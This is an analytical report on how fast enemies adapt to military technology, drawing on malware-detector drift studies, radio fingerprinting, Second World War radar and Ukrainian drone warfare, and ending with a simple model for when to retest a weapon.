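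### Fibre-optic drones as the other answer to jamming

While developers were still working on machine vision, both armies adopted fibre-optic drones, a simpler solution to jamming. These drones unwind a thin glass cable as they fly. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands as light, so jammers have no effect on it. The Lowy Institute says these drones are also harder to detect.

The Institute for the Study of War dates the impact of Russia's fibre-optic drones on Ukrainian forces to mid-2024. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, so Russian developers could produce these drones without waiting for vision software to mature. By 2025 Russia was making at least 6,000 a month of a single model, according to *Drone tech evolves every 3-6 months, leaving Europe buying outpaced systems* (Kiorri, 2026). Ukraine was still trying to catch up in June 2025.

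The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the drone's range to its own length. But it keeps a skilled pilot in control until impact, and the drone has no recognition model that could go out of date. Fibre-optic control and machine vision also compete for money and engineers. A Ukrainian company commander said in 2025 that his side was concentrating on fibre.

Tests of jammers lost validity more clearly here than tests of drones. As more drones switch to fibre-optic control, a jammer stops a smaller share of them, even if it works as well as ever against radio control. Armies still need jammers, though. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (August 2025) warned that Russia would continue to have plenty of radio-controlled drones.

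### What people mean by the adaptation cycle

Published figures for the speed of adaptation in Ukraine range from days to months, largely because they measure different things. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles that have shrunk from years to "weeks or even days". The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an article in Foreign Affairs on products that went from prototype to the front within weeks. Both sources describe how quickly Ukraine can build something new, not how quickly Russia can defeat it.

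Kiorri's figure of three to six months comes from Nikolaus Lang of the Boston Consulting Group, who was describing how often drone technology evolves. The Strategist gives more detailed figures, reporting that new battlefield technologies stayed in service for about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and barely four to six weeks by early 2025. It cites no source for these numbers. They also measure time until replacement, and people replace technologies for many reasons, so some may still have worked when they were replaced.

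According to a paper from the British think tank RUSI, reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2024), drones need updates to their software, behaviour, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks as the enemy improves its countermeasures. This is expert advice on a whole system, and any one of those parts could determine how often updates are needed. If the radio needs changing every six weeks, the vision model might need updating less often.

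Two other estimates do concern the contest with the enemy, but neither gives data. QOSHE's *How to Build Ukraine’s Military Edge Against Russia* (2025), a reposted commentary, says that a new gadget could survive a season in 2022 but only weeks by mid-2025. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, attributes an estimate of "just a few weeks" to unnamed analysts and applies it to tactics as well as technology.

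Individual cases are easier to interpret. *Fighting flight*, a magazine article on the radio contest, describes how Ukraine answered a threat around 500 megahertz with matching jammers weeks later. Those weeks are an adaptation time as this report uses the term, but for a change of frequency, since the Ukrainians already knew how to jam a drone and needed equipment for another band.

The large Turkish Bayraktar drone lasted longer. Ukraine lost almost all of its Bayraktars in the first months of the war, according to Meduza (2025). Russia countered them mainly with air-defence missiles it already had, so those months show how long it took to use existing weapons effectively against the drone.

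Making a drone resistant to jamming can take years. The American company Skydio's X2 drone used fixed radio frequencies because the US military requirements behind it dated from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The X2 struggled against Russian jamming in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing the jam-resistant X10D. Skydio had to change the whole drone, whereas the updates that take weeks are usually smaller.

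None of these figures measures how long a test result for a vision model stays valid. The six-week cycle is based on radios, airframes and purchasing habits, so it doesn't justify setting a retest date six weeks after acceptance.

Drone units could measure the real figure without an unusual amount of data. By a standard calculation, about 150 independent attacks in each of two periods would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one version's hit rate from 75% to 60%. They would have to record misses as well as verified hits, note which drones had locked on, and leave some drones on the old software long enough to compare.

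## Malware detectors and radio-transmitter classifiers measured over time

Armed forces publish very little about how their classifiers' accuracy changes over time, and drone units in Ukraine have released no hit rates for one version of a vision model at successive dates. Computer security researchers have measured accuracy over time for malware detectors, which separate harmful programs from harmless ones and which attackers try to evade by rewriting their programs. Researchers have also measured it for classifiers that identify individual radio transmitters. Nobody was trying to fool the software in those radio experiments, so they show how much accuracy a classifier can lose without an enemy.

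### Why a random split inflates the score

Developers test a classifier on examples that were not used to train it. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common method, they shuffle all their examples, divide them into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. If the examples are programs from a three-year period, developers train the classifier partly on programs from the third year and test it partly on programs from the first.

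Those later programs could not have been available on the day of deployment. Having them in the training set makes the test easier because malware comes in families whose members share much of their code. Suppose a family first appears in March 2016 and the collection contains 50 variants of it. A random split puts about 45 in the training set, so the other five resemble programs the detector was trained on. A detector deployed at the end of 2014 would have been trained on none of the 50.

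A time-ordered test removes this error by training the classifier on programs up to a certain date and testing it on programs from later months. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) added two rules. Harmful and harmless programs must come from the same months, or the classifier may just learn to tell old programs from new ones. The test must contain a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

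The share matters because of how researchers score detectors. Precision is the fraction of flagged apps that really are malware, and recall is the fraction of malware that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The same malware detector can get different F1 scores depending on how much of the test set is malicious. If a detector flags 80% of malware and 5% of harmless apps, then among 1,000 apps with 100 malicious ones, it makes 80 correct detections and 45 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.71. With 900 malicious apps, it makes 720 correct detections and five false alarms, and its F1 rises to 0.89. A military test range with many tanks and few civilian trucks would inflate a vehicle classifier's score in the same way.

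### What happened when researchers put the apps in order

Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained detectors on the first year and tested them on each month of the next two years. Drebin, a detector that looks for features such as permissions and suspicious function calls, had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 in the time-ordered test. For MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

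Most of the errors were missed malware. In the time-ordered test, Drebin's precision averaged 0.75 but its recall averaged only 0.48, so it missed more than half the malware. MaMaDroid missed about four-fifths.

Only part of the drop from 0.91 to 0.58 is due to ageing, because the test that produced the 0.91 was too easy. A better measure of ageing would start with the score in the first month after training. Drebin did better than a deep-learning detector for the first few months, but the deep-learning detector did better over the full two years, with an average of 0.64. A buyer who tested both soon after training would have picked Drebin, which aged faster.

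It is hard to say how much of the decline opponents caused. Malware authors in 2015 and 2016 were probably trying to evade commercial antivirus products rather than these research detectors, and harmless apps were changing too.

### Later tests, and what the date of a test can hide

Newer studies cover much longer periods. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The detector with the best initial score had an F1 of 0.97 on unseen apps from the training years, but averaged 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 0.47 on apps from 2018 onward. Results in the two later periods varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.27. *LAMDA*'s training and test data contained far more malware than Pendlebury's, so the two studies' scores are not directly comparable.

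The share of malware that this detector missed rose from 2% to 51% and then 64%, while its false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps. A detector that labels anything unfamiliar as harmless would produce this pattern even if malware and harmless apps had changed equally, so the figures don't show that only the malware had changed.

*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared malware detectors that used an app's code features, its behaviour while running, or a graph of its function calls. For one type of detector, F1 using code features fell from 0.92 to 0.40 in the nearer test years and 0.36 in the later ones. F1 using behaviour fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25, although behaviour might be expected to be harder to disguise than code. The best combination of features scored 0.48 in the later years, which was better than any single source but still a large loss.

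Even a correctly ordered test can mislead if it uses only one starting date. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Drebin on one year and tested it on the next, using four different starting dates. The scores were 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, a variation the researchers call "temporal luck". On a second collection from the same years, which also followed the earlier rules, the scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. The collections differed in where the apps came from, how the researchers dated them and how many antivirus programs had to agree that an app was malicious.

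The source of the apps could matter more than their age. Drebin scored 0.78 when Chow and colleagues trained and tested it on apps from Google's store, but 0.27 when they tested the store-trained version on apps from other markets. In another experiment, the harmful apps all came from one source and the harmless ones from the other. Drebin scored 0.90, but only 0.08 after the researchers swapped the sources in the test, because it had largely learned to recognise the market. An army that accepts a classifier in one region and uses it in another a year later could mistake a failure caused by the change of region for ageing.

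### What retraining recovers

Pendlebury and colleagues also retrained Drebin every month. In one version they used every new app; otherwise they labelled only the apps the detector was least certain about and added those to its training data.

| Apps labelled over 24 months | Average per month | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 709 | 30 | 0.71 |
| 3,589 | 150 | 0.78 |
| 7,189 | 300 | 0.80 |
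| 17,989 | 750 | 0.82 |
| 71,988 | 3,000 | 0.82 |

The first 709 labels produced a little over half of the possible improvement. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 150 apps a month would take about two days, and labelling all 3,000 would take more than a month.

The results are similar for Windows programs. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, tested monthly retraining on 1.5 million files. Average F1 was 0.66 without retraining, 0.91 with every new file labelled and 0.90 with only a tenth labelled. Labelling a tenth would still mean about 6,000 labels a month if the files were spread evenly over two years. With 1% labelled, the best method reached 0.78. Part of the loss without retraining may have occurred because the files came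 from two releases with different sampling methods. On Android apps, full retraining improved one detector's score by much less, from 0.80 to 0.85.

When Minnei and colleagues added the detector's most confident answers on new files to its training data, without any human labels, its average F1 on Windows files was between 0.55 and 0.61, lower than without retraining. The detector was training on its own errors, and jammers that learn in flight face a similar risk because they also have to judge their own success.

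The monthly experiments don't show how long one round of retraining stays effective, because the next round always follows within weeks. *MANTIS* (2025) gives a better idea, from a detector of malicious internet domains that its operators retrain daily. When they tested it without retraining, they noticed a decline in precision after 14 days, though the average loss was still within about three percentage points after three weeks. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) found that retraining more often than about every two weeks brought diminishing benefits. The two studies used different kinds of detector and different measures, so they don't establish a two-week rule.

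The loss grows over longer periods. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), a study of Windows malware, the oldest model's detection rate was often as much as 15 percentage points below that of the most recent models. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier study, found that regular retraining does not guarantee steady performance either.

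All these retraining results assume that someone can supply correct labels quickly. Researchers usually take labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus programs, and Pendlebury and colleagues note that its verdicts take about a year to settle. An experiment that simulates retraining in March may therefore use labels that nobody could have trusted until the following year. Researchers also tend to leave out apps that only a few antivirus programs flag, although a detector in use has to deal with them. According to Chow and colleagues, over 56% of the apps that at least one program had flagged in a large Android collection would be excluded by a four-detection minimum.

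### When the opponent studies the classifier

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives a stricter account of adversarial drift. Only the malicious examples change, because opponents alter them to make the classifier fail. The changes also depend on the classifier in use, since opponents probe it to learn what it accepts and alter their examples accordingly.

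A time-ordered test on old data can't include an enemy's reaction to a new classifier. Suppose two armies deploy vehicle classifiers against the same enemy, one relying on a vehicle's outline and the other on its engine heat. The enemy then has a reason to change the outline with frames and netting and to cool the exhaust. Neither army could have collected examples of these changes beforehand, because the enemy had no reason to make them until it faced the classifiers.

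Retraining also works less well against deliberate evasion than against ordinary drift. *REPLICANT* (2026) measured the two separately and found that retraining on new samples recovered much of the loss from drift but barely reduced evasion. A classifier's average score could therefore recover after retraining while one enemy method still worked almost every time.

A drift alarm watches for changes and tells developers when to retrain, so they don't have to do it on a fixed schedule. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) tested this on apps from 2013 to 2019. Retraining improved three detectors by 15 to 23%, and waiting for an alarm reduced performance by only 2.3% on average while requiring far fewer rounds of retraining. But the apps came from a historical collection and weren't designed to avoid that alarm, so the test doesn't show how well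 it would work against malware that was.

The most direct alarm compares the classifier's answers with correct labels, which are expensive. Another needs no labels and looks for any change in the inputs, but it also goes off for harmless changes. Sethi and Kantardzic had earlier proposed counting the inputs about which the classifier is uncertain. An opponent who understands the classifier can evade this alarm by using examples that the classifier confidently accepts. The alarm then stays silent while detection fails, and analysts who label only uncertain cases never see the missed examples they need. An opponent could also set off alarms on purpose to waste the analysts' time.

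A classifier's confidence may be a poor guide to whether it is right, even without an opponent. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) argue that high accuracy is weak evidence that confidence estimates will remain reliable as the data change.

Sethi and Kantardzic use a second, hidden model to detect drift. They divide the features into two groups and train a model on each, but an opponent can observe only the first model's decisions. An opponent who learns to fool the first model will usually fool the second only partly, so the two start to disagree, which triggers a request for labels. In simulated attacks, this method detected drift that conventional alarms missed, and it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average.

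The visible model has less evidence to work with, which makes it easier to fool at first. Sethi and Kantardzic accept this because an opponent can learn from a model that uses every feature how to imitate harmless examples completely. Retraining on those features then can't separate the imitations from the harmless examples. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, describe a choice between delaying an attack and recovering from it quickly. A military designer would accept that an enemy would adapt sooner, in exchange for earlier warning and a faster repair. The arrangement has not been tested in a real war, though, and an enemy who captured the equipment might find the hidden model.

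### Radio transmitters that change by themselves

Two radios of the same model never transmit identically. One may transmit a few parts per million above its nominal frequency, and another may slightly distort the signal as it amplifies it. A radio-fingerprinting classifier learns these small flaws to recognise individual transmitters, even when several send the same message.

Accuracy falls when the training and test recordings come from different days. Researchers have widely blamed the channel, meaning everything between the two antennas. Radio waves reflect off walls and furniture, and the reflections combine with the direct signal. If someone moves a cabinet, the received signal changes even though the transmitter has not, and a classifier that partly learned the room's reflections will make mistakes.

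*The Day-After-Tomorrow* (AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri, 2023) found that restarting the transmitters also lowered accuracy, so the channel was not the only cause. In a controlled setting, accuracy fell from about 1 when the transmitters stayed on to about 0.5 when they were switched off and on again.

Temperature can have a similar effect. Suppose two transmitters are set to 2.4 gigahertz, but the first transmits three millionths too high and the second four millionths too high, a difference of 2,400 hertz. If the first warms up and its frequency rises by one millionth, it will have the frequency error that the classifier associates with the second. Because a transmitter warms up again after a restart, temperature may also explain part of what AlHazbi and colleagues observed.

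*Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026) compared three classifiers that handle temperature differently. All three were fairly stable over a ten-minute period in which the device's temperature barely changed. As the time between the training and test recordings grew, accuracy fell to about 40% for the classifier that ignored temperature and about 90% for the one designed to be insensitive to it, but stayed above 97% for the one that took temperature into account. The first two did considerably worse still when the researchers tested them at a different location.

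Taking temperature into account worked well because temperature does not start varying in new ways once engineers correct for it, whereas a malware author may well change methods after a detector update.

The radio results also mean that a large fall in accuracy is not in itself evidence of an enemy. Subtracting the radio loss from the malware loss would not reveal the enemy's share, because the two kinds of classifier work on different data. For software that identifies radars, a better baseline would be its own accuracy on neutral civilian radars. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on both enemy and civilian radars, the likely cause is its own equipment or surroundings. If accuracy falls only on enemy radars, the enemy is a more likely explanation, though enemy radars can also change for ordinary reasons, such as routine replacement.

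### How an army's enemy differs from a malware author

Malware authors have much better access to the systems they want to defeat than military enemies do. Sethi and colleagues point out that malware authors can probe a detector with the same access as any ordinary user. They can submit many versions of a program, see which ones the detector accepts, and easily try again. An enemy facing a military classifier usually sees only whether an attack follows. Each trial may destroy a vehicle, and a miss could be due to jamming, bad weather or a poor pilot. Changing a vehicle also takes longer than changing a program. Malware detectors may therefore lose accuracy faster than military classifiers do.

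The difference shrinks once the enemy captures a working system, as Russian specialists nearly did with the damaged Bumblebee drone. If the software still runs, the enemy can test it on any number of painted, covered or dummy vehicles without risking them in combat.

Retraining is also harder for armies. VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to Kamol and colleagues, and analysts can examine a suspicious program for as long as they need. A drone unit may see a new decoy only a few times and never learn whether the object it hit was a real tank. An army could therefore take far longer to collect 709 labels, the number that greatly improved Drebin.

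## How fast enemies adapted, and what set the pace

During the Second World War, German submarines based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic and surface on the way to recharge their batteries. British aircraft hunted them there, and both sides' records give monthly figures. These figures come close to what malware researchers get by rerunning a detector on data from any month, which nobody can do with a 1943 radar.

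McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990) measures how well the search worked by dividing sightings by flying hours and by the number of submarines per square mile. In May 1943, aircraft made 98 sightings in 5,350 hours, with an average of about 11 submarines in 130,000 square miles of sea. That equals searching 210 square miles an hour without missing any submarines.

In June 1942 the British began night patrols with a metre-wave radar and a searchlight for the final approach. In McCue's monthly data, the search rate averaged 228 square miles an hour from June to September. The Germans introduced Metox, a receiver that could pick up the radar, in September, and the rate fell to 60 from October to December. A new 10-centimetre radar, which Metox could not detect, helped raise the rate to 185 between April and June 1943. The rate then fell to 30 between August and October. The Germans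 had no working receiver for the new radar until October, so most of this fall probably came from Admiral Dönitz's order that his submarines stay submerged as much as possible.

Both falls came as the days were getting shorter, so McCue corrected for the season in two ways. He still found that results generally improved with new British equipment and declined with German countermeasures. On average, an innovation helped immediately, but after six to eight weeks the results swung against the side that had introduced it. Good and bad spells lasted four or five months, although this pattern was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard.

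### Jammers and roadside bombs in Iraq

Attackers in Iraq set off many of their early roadside bombs by radio, using parts from doorbells, burglar alarms and radio-controlled cars. A jammer could block the signal. The US Army began ordering Warlock jammers in large numbers near the end of 2003, according to Microwave Journal's *Road Hazards*.

By October 2004, British defence intelligence had noticed attackers making more use of command wires, which carry the firing signal along the ground and are unaffected by jammers, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Military equipment (post-conflict)*. Radio-triggered bombs were still about 75% of the total. The analysts saw the shift as a deliberate attempt to get round the jammers and predicted that better jammers would lead to more of it. The Inquiry also records that the first attack with a passive infrared trigger in the British sector came in May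 2005 and that command wires became more common from 2006.

SRC, which makes the later Duke jammer, says the share of bombs triggered by radio fell from over 90% in 2005 to under 15% by 2008. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the British estimate of 75%, and SRC has an interest in crediting its product, but both sources describe a move away from radio.

A jammer that had to block 95% of radio triggers might therefore still have passed its acceptance test in 2008, while a requirement to protect 95% of patrols from bombs would have been out of date. Some jammers probably also became less effective against radio triggers. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, a defence executive says that bomb makers outpaced every new countermeasure, especially the Warlock jammer, but the claim comes without figures on how often the jammers worked or failed.

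US officials told Military Times, in *New gear puts electronic warfare on the offensive* (2013), that the return to wires and pressure plates was a sign of the jammers' success. Their claim is reasonable, even though they ran the programme, because someone has to bury or hide a wire and wait at the other end. War on the Rocks reports that the number of attacks needed to cause one casualty in Iraq rose from five to 20, though armour also contributed. The Biscay patrols similarly hindered submarines they did not sink. In McCue's model, the patrols saved 26 merchant ships through sinkings alone, but 145 when the time other submarines lost by crossing underwater is included.

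### The cases compared

Adaptation time in the table runs to the first effective countermeasure, with later ones added where they matter.

| System | First use | Adaptation time | Size of the fall | Repair time | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German radars against foil | before July 1943 | unknown, because the British held the foil back | bomber losses down from about 5% to 1.5% | days (visual hunting), six months (new radar) | good counts, several causes |
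| Foil | July 1943 | days (visual hunting), six months (new radar) | bomber losses up from 1.5% to 4.1% in ten days | weeks after a capture | good counts, several causes |
| Metre-wave radar, Biscay | June 1942 | three months | search rate down 74% | five to seven months | monthly data, fall not adjusted for season |
| 10-centimetre radar, Biscay | February 1943 | five months (tactics), eight (receiver) | search rate down 84% | no full repair by January 1944 | monthly data, fall not adjusted for season |
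| SA-2 missile | July 1965 | about nine months (evasive flying), 18 (pods) | from 6.1 to 1.6 aircraft per 100 missiles | unknown | disputed counts |
| American jamming pods | January 1967 as standard equipment | ten months | eight aircraft lost in four days, rate unknown | probably days | official history |
| SA-6 missile | October 1973 | under nine years | no Israeli aircraft reported lost in the 1982 attack | unknown | largely the winner's account |
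| Roadside-bomb jammers | about late 2003 | about a year | unknown against radio triggers | unknown | intelligence reports and a maker's claim |
| Excalibur shell | by September 2022 | about six months | hit rate down from 55% or 70% to 6% | unknown | leaked assessments, many shells unobserved |
| JDAM bomb | February 2023 | weeks | unknown | weeks to three months | leaked assessments |
| GBU-39 bomb, air-dropped | November 2023 | none seen in five months | none seen | none needed | leaked assessments, short period |
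| Ukrainian defences against Iskander-type missiles | unknown | unknown | interceptions down from 37% to 18%, partly chance | unknown | public strike data, few attacks |
| Drones with machine vision | by 2024 | unknown | unknown | unknown | interviews and makers' claims |

In eight of the nine cases with a known adaptation time, the enemy had some effective response within about a year. The exception is the SA-6, but Israel and Syria fought little between 1973 and 1982.

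### What made adaptation fast or slow

Enemies adapted fastest when they already had the equipment they needed. Metox was an existing French receiver, the Luftwaffe already had day fighters, and Russia had jammers that worked against GPS. Pilots over North Vietnam could dodge an SA-2 in the aircraft they were already flying. New equipment took longer. Even with development already under way, German night fighters waited six months for a radar that could detect aircraft through the foil. A receiver that could detect the 10-centimetre radar took eight months, and McCue doesn't consider such receivers truly effective until April 1944, another six months later.

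A change of tactics can also last. Staying submerged kept more of its effect over time than the average German innovation, though the submarines lost many days at sea as a result.

Wrong diagnoses caused some of the longest delays. The Luftwaffe recovered a 10-centimetre radar from a crashed bomber almost as soon as the British introduced it, but six months passed before the Germans connected it with their submarine losses. In May 1943 they tried a receiver for that wavelength, but it was not sensitive enough to pick up the radar. When it detected nothing, they took that as evidence that no such radar was in use.

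The Germans suspected an infrared detector instead, and the paint they used against it made their submarines easier to find by radar. They also blamed radio waves from Metox. A British prisoner encouraged this theory with a false story, and in August Dönitz ordered his crews to switch Metox off.

Captured equipment therefore helps only if someone understands which problem it explains. The British knew what they were looking for when a German night fighter landed in Suffolk in July 1944, and they were using longer foil strips within weeks. By then the Germans had learned from their own mistake. When a bomber carrying a 3-centimetre radar crashed in Berlin in January 1944, they immediately started work on a receiver because they expected the British to eventually use that radar against submarines.

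Armies may now find it easier to work out what is hitting them. Russian forces systematically monitor social media and study battlefield footage, according to Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025). An army that publishes videos of its successful strikes could be helping its enemies work out what hit them.

Transmitting makes a system easier to study, but only for an enemy with a suitable receiver. The 10-centimetre radar transmitted for eight months before the Germans could detect it reliably enough to be useful. Even before that receiver existed, British crews took precautions, such as turning down the radar's power as they approached a submarine so that its operator would not think the signal important. Excalibur and the JDAM don't need to transmit to find their targets, but Russia still found a countermeasure within months. Both weapons rely on GPS, whose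 frequencies are public.

Heavy losses give an enemy a reason to hurry. British aircraft sank one submarine a month in the Bay from February to April 1943, then seven in May (one of them Italian), four in June and 13 in July. That month, Dönitz ordered his submarines to stay submerged. But he could not tell from the losses what was causing them, and the Germans took until September to identify the radar. It is hard to say how much adaptation generally speeds up when a weapon does more harm, because nearly every weapon in the table hurt the enemy enough to interest historians, and there are no harmless ones for comparison.

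### What the histories leave out

Histories tend to cover weapons that mattered and countermeasures that worked. Suppose armies introduce 20 weapons and enemies counter eight of them within a year. If historians wrote about all eight but only two of the other 12, a reader would conclude that enemies countered 80% of the weapons within a year, when the true figure is 40%. The GBU-39 is in the table because Ukrainian assessors happened to study it alongside weapons that were failing.

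McCue's averages are still somewhat selective. They leave out two German receivers, Wanz and Borkum, because these covered the wrong wavelengths and could not have worked. The Germans also had little success with balloon decoys and with submarines that carried extra anti-aircraft guns to fight off the patrols. The average effect of a German innovation therefore includes only those with some chance of success, and overstates what a typical attempt achieved.

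Secrecy has the opposite effect, since a countermeasure held in store, as the British foil was, leaves no trace in combat records.

Evidence from Ukraine has its own biases. For *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone developers, and she describes innovation cycles that last weeks. UNSW's *World-first report reveals the realities of drone warfare in Ukraine* (2026) quotes her warning against drawing lessons from selective footage and anecdotes. Interviews are better evidence than video clips, but people whose job is to modify drones may remember what changed more readily than what stayed the same.

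Molloy gives one concrete example. In 2023 attack drones mainly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and there were not enough jammers to cover them all. A jammer built for the two original bands would have lost much of its value even if it still passed its original test.

Radio-controlled drones as a whole lasted much longer than those frequencies. The Australian Army Research Centre lists the belief that air defences and electronic warfare would rapidly neutralise drones among the myths from before the war in Ukraine that the fighting disproved. An estimate of how fast drones become obsolete therefore has to specify whether it refers to a frequency, a model or radio-controlled drones in general.

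Wartime speeds may also be a poor guide to peacetime. A test result probably stays valid longer in peacetime, because an enemy who isn't fighting sees a weapon less often and has less reason to rush. But he may have years to prepare, and the weapon's owner won't see the effect until a war starts, so the owner has fewer chances to notice that the result is out of date. Israel's jammers failed against the SA-6 from the first day of the 1973 war, and Israel then had almost nine years to prepare before the 1982 war.

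### Where learned systems differ

A camera transmits nothing, so a tank crew gets no radio warning that a classifier is examining their vehicle. This should keep the test result valid for longer, because the enemy will find it harder to identify the cause of their losses. The evidence is indirect, mainly that the Germans spent months in 1943 looking for the wrong detector. Excalibur also transmitted nothing, which is a reason not to expect too much extra time.

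The advantage is smaller if the camera sends its pictures by radio. One of Molloy's interviewees said that anyone who tuned a receiver to an analogue drone's video frequency could see its target. Digital links that hop between frequencies make this much harder. Even then, the enemy can examine the wreckage and notice which vehicles the drones keep missing.

Test results should stay valid for less time when many drones run identical copies of a model, because a decoy that reliably fools one drone will probably fool them all. Older equipment had this weakness too. The change to a 10-centimetre wavelength made every Metox receiver useless against the new radar, and a slight change in the SA-2 radar's frequency affected all the pods tuned to the old band. Ground crews could retune individual pods, but copies of a model all have the same learned errors. A fleet's hit rate could therefore drop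 within days of the enemy finding a good decoy, and a test passed the month before would have given no warning.

No public combat data show how often this happens with vision models. An army could reduce the risk by using two models trained on different features, since a decoy made for one might not fool the other, but it would have to test both.

If an enemy can study a captured model in private, tests should also go out of date sooner, and this may matter more than any other difference. British scientists did something similar when they tried foil strips against a captured German radar before the bombing of Hamburg. With a working model, the enemy could try out disguises as freely as malware authors test their programs, then keep the best one for an important attack. The evidence for military models is only by analogy, and capture may not help quickly if the software is encrypted, as Defense.info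 reports it is on both sides in Ukraine.

A learned system can also lose accuracy without any enemy action, which further shortens the time its test results stay valid. This difference has better experimental support than the others. In one controlled experiment, a classifier's accuracy in recognising radio transmitters fell by half after the transmitters restarted. But that was a laboratory system, and a classifier for tanks may be more stable.

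Fast retraining can restore performance, but it doesn't keep the old test result valid, because the new version needs its own test. Retraining the malware detector Drebin every month, for example, produced a different program each time. If an army retrains every month and testing takes three months, three newer versions will exist by the time a version passes its test.

Testing can easily take that long. According to RAND's interviews, testing an F-35 software update takes six months on average. The quickest repair in the table, retuning the jamming pods in 1967, avoided most of this work because the pods already had controls for changing frequency. An army could similarly train and test several versions of a model in advance and hold some back until the enemy adapts to the first.

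## Calculating how long a test result lasts and when to retest

Enemies in the historical record took anywhere from weeks to years to adapt, so the record doesn't support a single retest date. A simple model can turn an estimate of how fast an enemy adapts into a retest date, and trying different inputs shows which estimates matter most. All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for a military system that uses machine learning.

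### From an arrival rate to a shelf life

Suppose a weapon already in combat passes its test. It succeeds 95% of the time until the enemy has a countermeasure and 10% of the time afterwards. The countermeasure arrives suddenly, and if it hasn't arrived yet, it is as likely to arrive today as on any other day. If L is the average number of arrivals per month, the chance that none has come within t months of the test is e^(−Lt). Writing p0 for the success rate before the countermeasure and p1 for the rate after it, the expected success rate at time t is:

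p1 + (p0 − p1)e^(−Lt)

This starts at p0 and sinks toward p1. Setting it equal to the required success rate r and solving for t gives the shelf life of the test result:

t = (1/L) ln[(p0 − p1)/(r − p1)]

For a requirement of 90%, the logarithm is ln(0.85/0.80), or 0.061. If a countermeasure takes five months to arrive on average, the shelf life is 0.061 × 5 = 0.3 months, or about 9 days. Five months is about how long the submarine hunters' good and bad spells lasted in the Bay of Biscay. If the average is 24 months, the shelf life is about six weeks.

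These figures are far shorter than the arrival times because the expected success rate is an average over two situations. In this model, the weapon succeeds 95% of the time before a countermeasure arrives and 10% of the time afterward, so the average drops to 90% once the chance that a countermeasure has arrived reaches 5.9%. On the ninth day, the weapon is still as good as it was in the test in 94 cases out of 100. The result has expired only because the owner can no longer ignore the 6% chance that a countermeasure has arrived.

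The shelf life therefore depends on how much room the weapon has above its requirement and how badly a countermeasure would hurt it.

| Inputs, with a mean arrival time of five months | Shelf life |
|---|---|
| 95% before, 10% after, 90% required | 9 days |
| 99% before, 10% after, 90% required | 16 days |
| 95% before, 50% after, 90% required | 18 days |
| 95% before, 10% after, 80% required | 30 days |
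| 95% before, 10% after, 50% required | 3.8 months |

The assumption of a constant arrival rate matters even more. It allows for a countermeasure on the first day, which is unrealistic if the enemy starts from nothing. Suppose the enemy needs at least two months to examine wreckage and build equipment, then another three on average to get it right. The mean is still five months, but the shelf life rises from 9 days to 2.2 months. If the arrival rate instead climbs steadily from zero, with the same mean, the shelf life is about six weeks. That is closer to what McCue found in the Bay of Biscay, where results turned against an innovation after six to eight weeks.

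An enemy that already has a countermeasure in storage, as the British had with their foil, can reduce a test result's shelf life to zero. So to set a shelf life, the owner has to judge how soon a countermeasure could plausibly appear, as well as how long adaptation takes on average.

### How often to retest

Now suppose the owner tests the weapon every T months, finds any countermeasure that has arrived, and repairs the weapon on the spot. Each interval then starts free of countermeasures. The expected number of good months in an interval is the area under the curve e^(−Lt) from 0 to T, which is (1 − e^(−LT))/L. Dividing by T gives the share of time in which the weapon works as tested. For the remaining share, the weapon is degraded and its owner doesn't know:

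1 − (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT)

| Time between tests | Share degraded and unaware, mean arrival 5 months | Share degraded and unaware, mean arrival 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 2% |
| 3 months | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 42% | 12% |
| 12 months | 62% | 21% |

When tests are frequent, the share is close to LT/2. On average, a countermeasure that arrives between two tests arrives halfway through the interval and goes unnoticed for the remaining half.

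Testing more often reduces this share but costs more. If each test costs c and each degraded month costs d, the average monthly bill is about c/T for the tests plus dLT/2 for the degraded time. Lengthening the interval shrinks the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c/(Ld))

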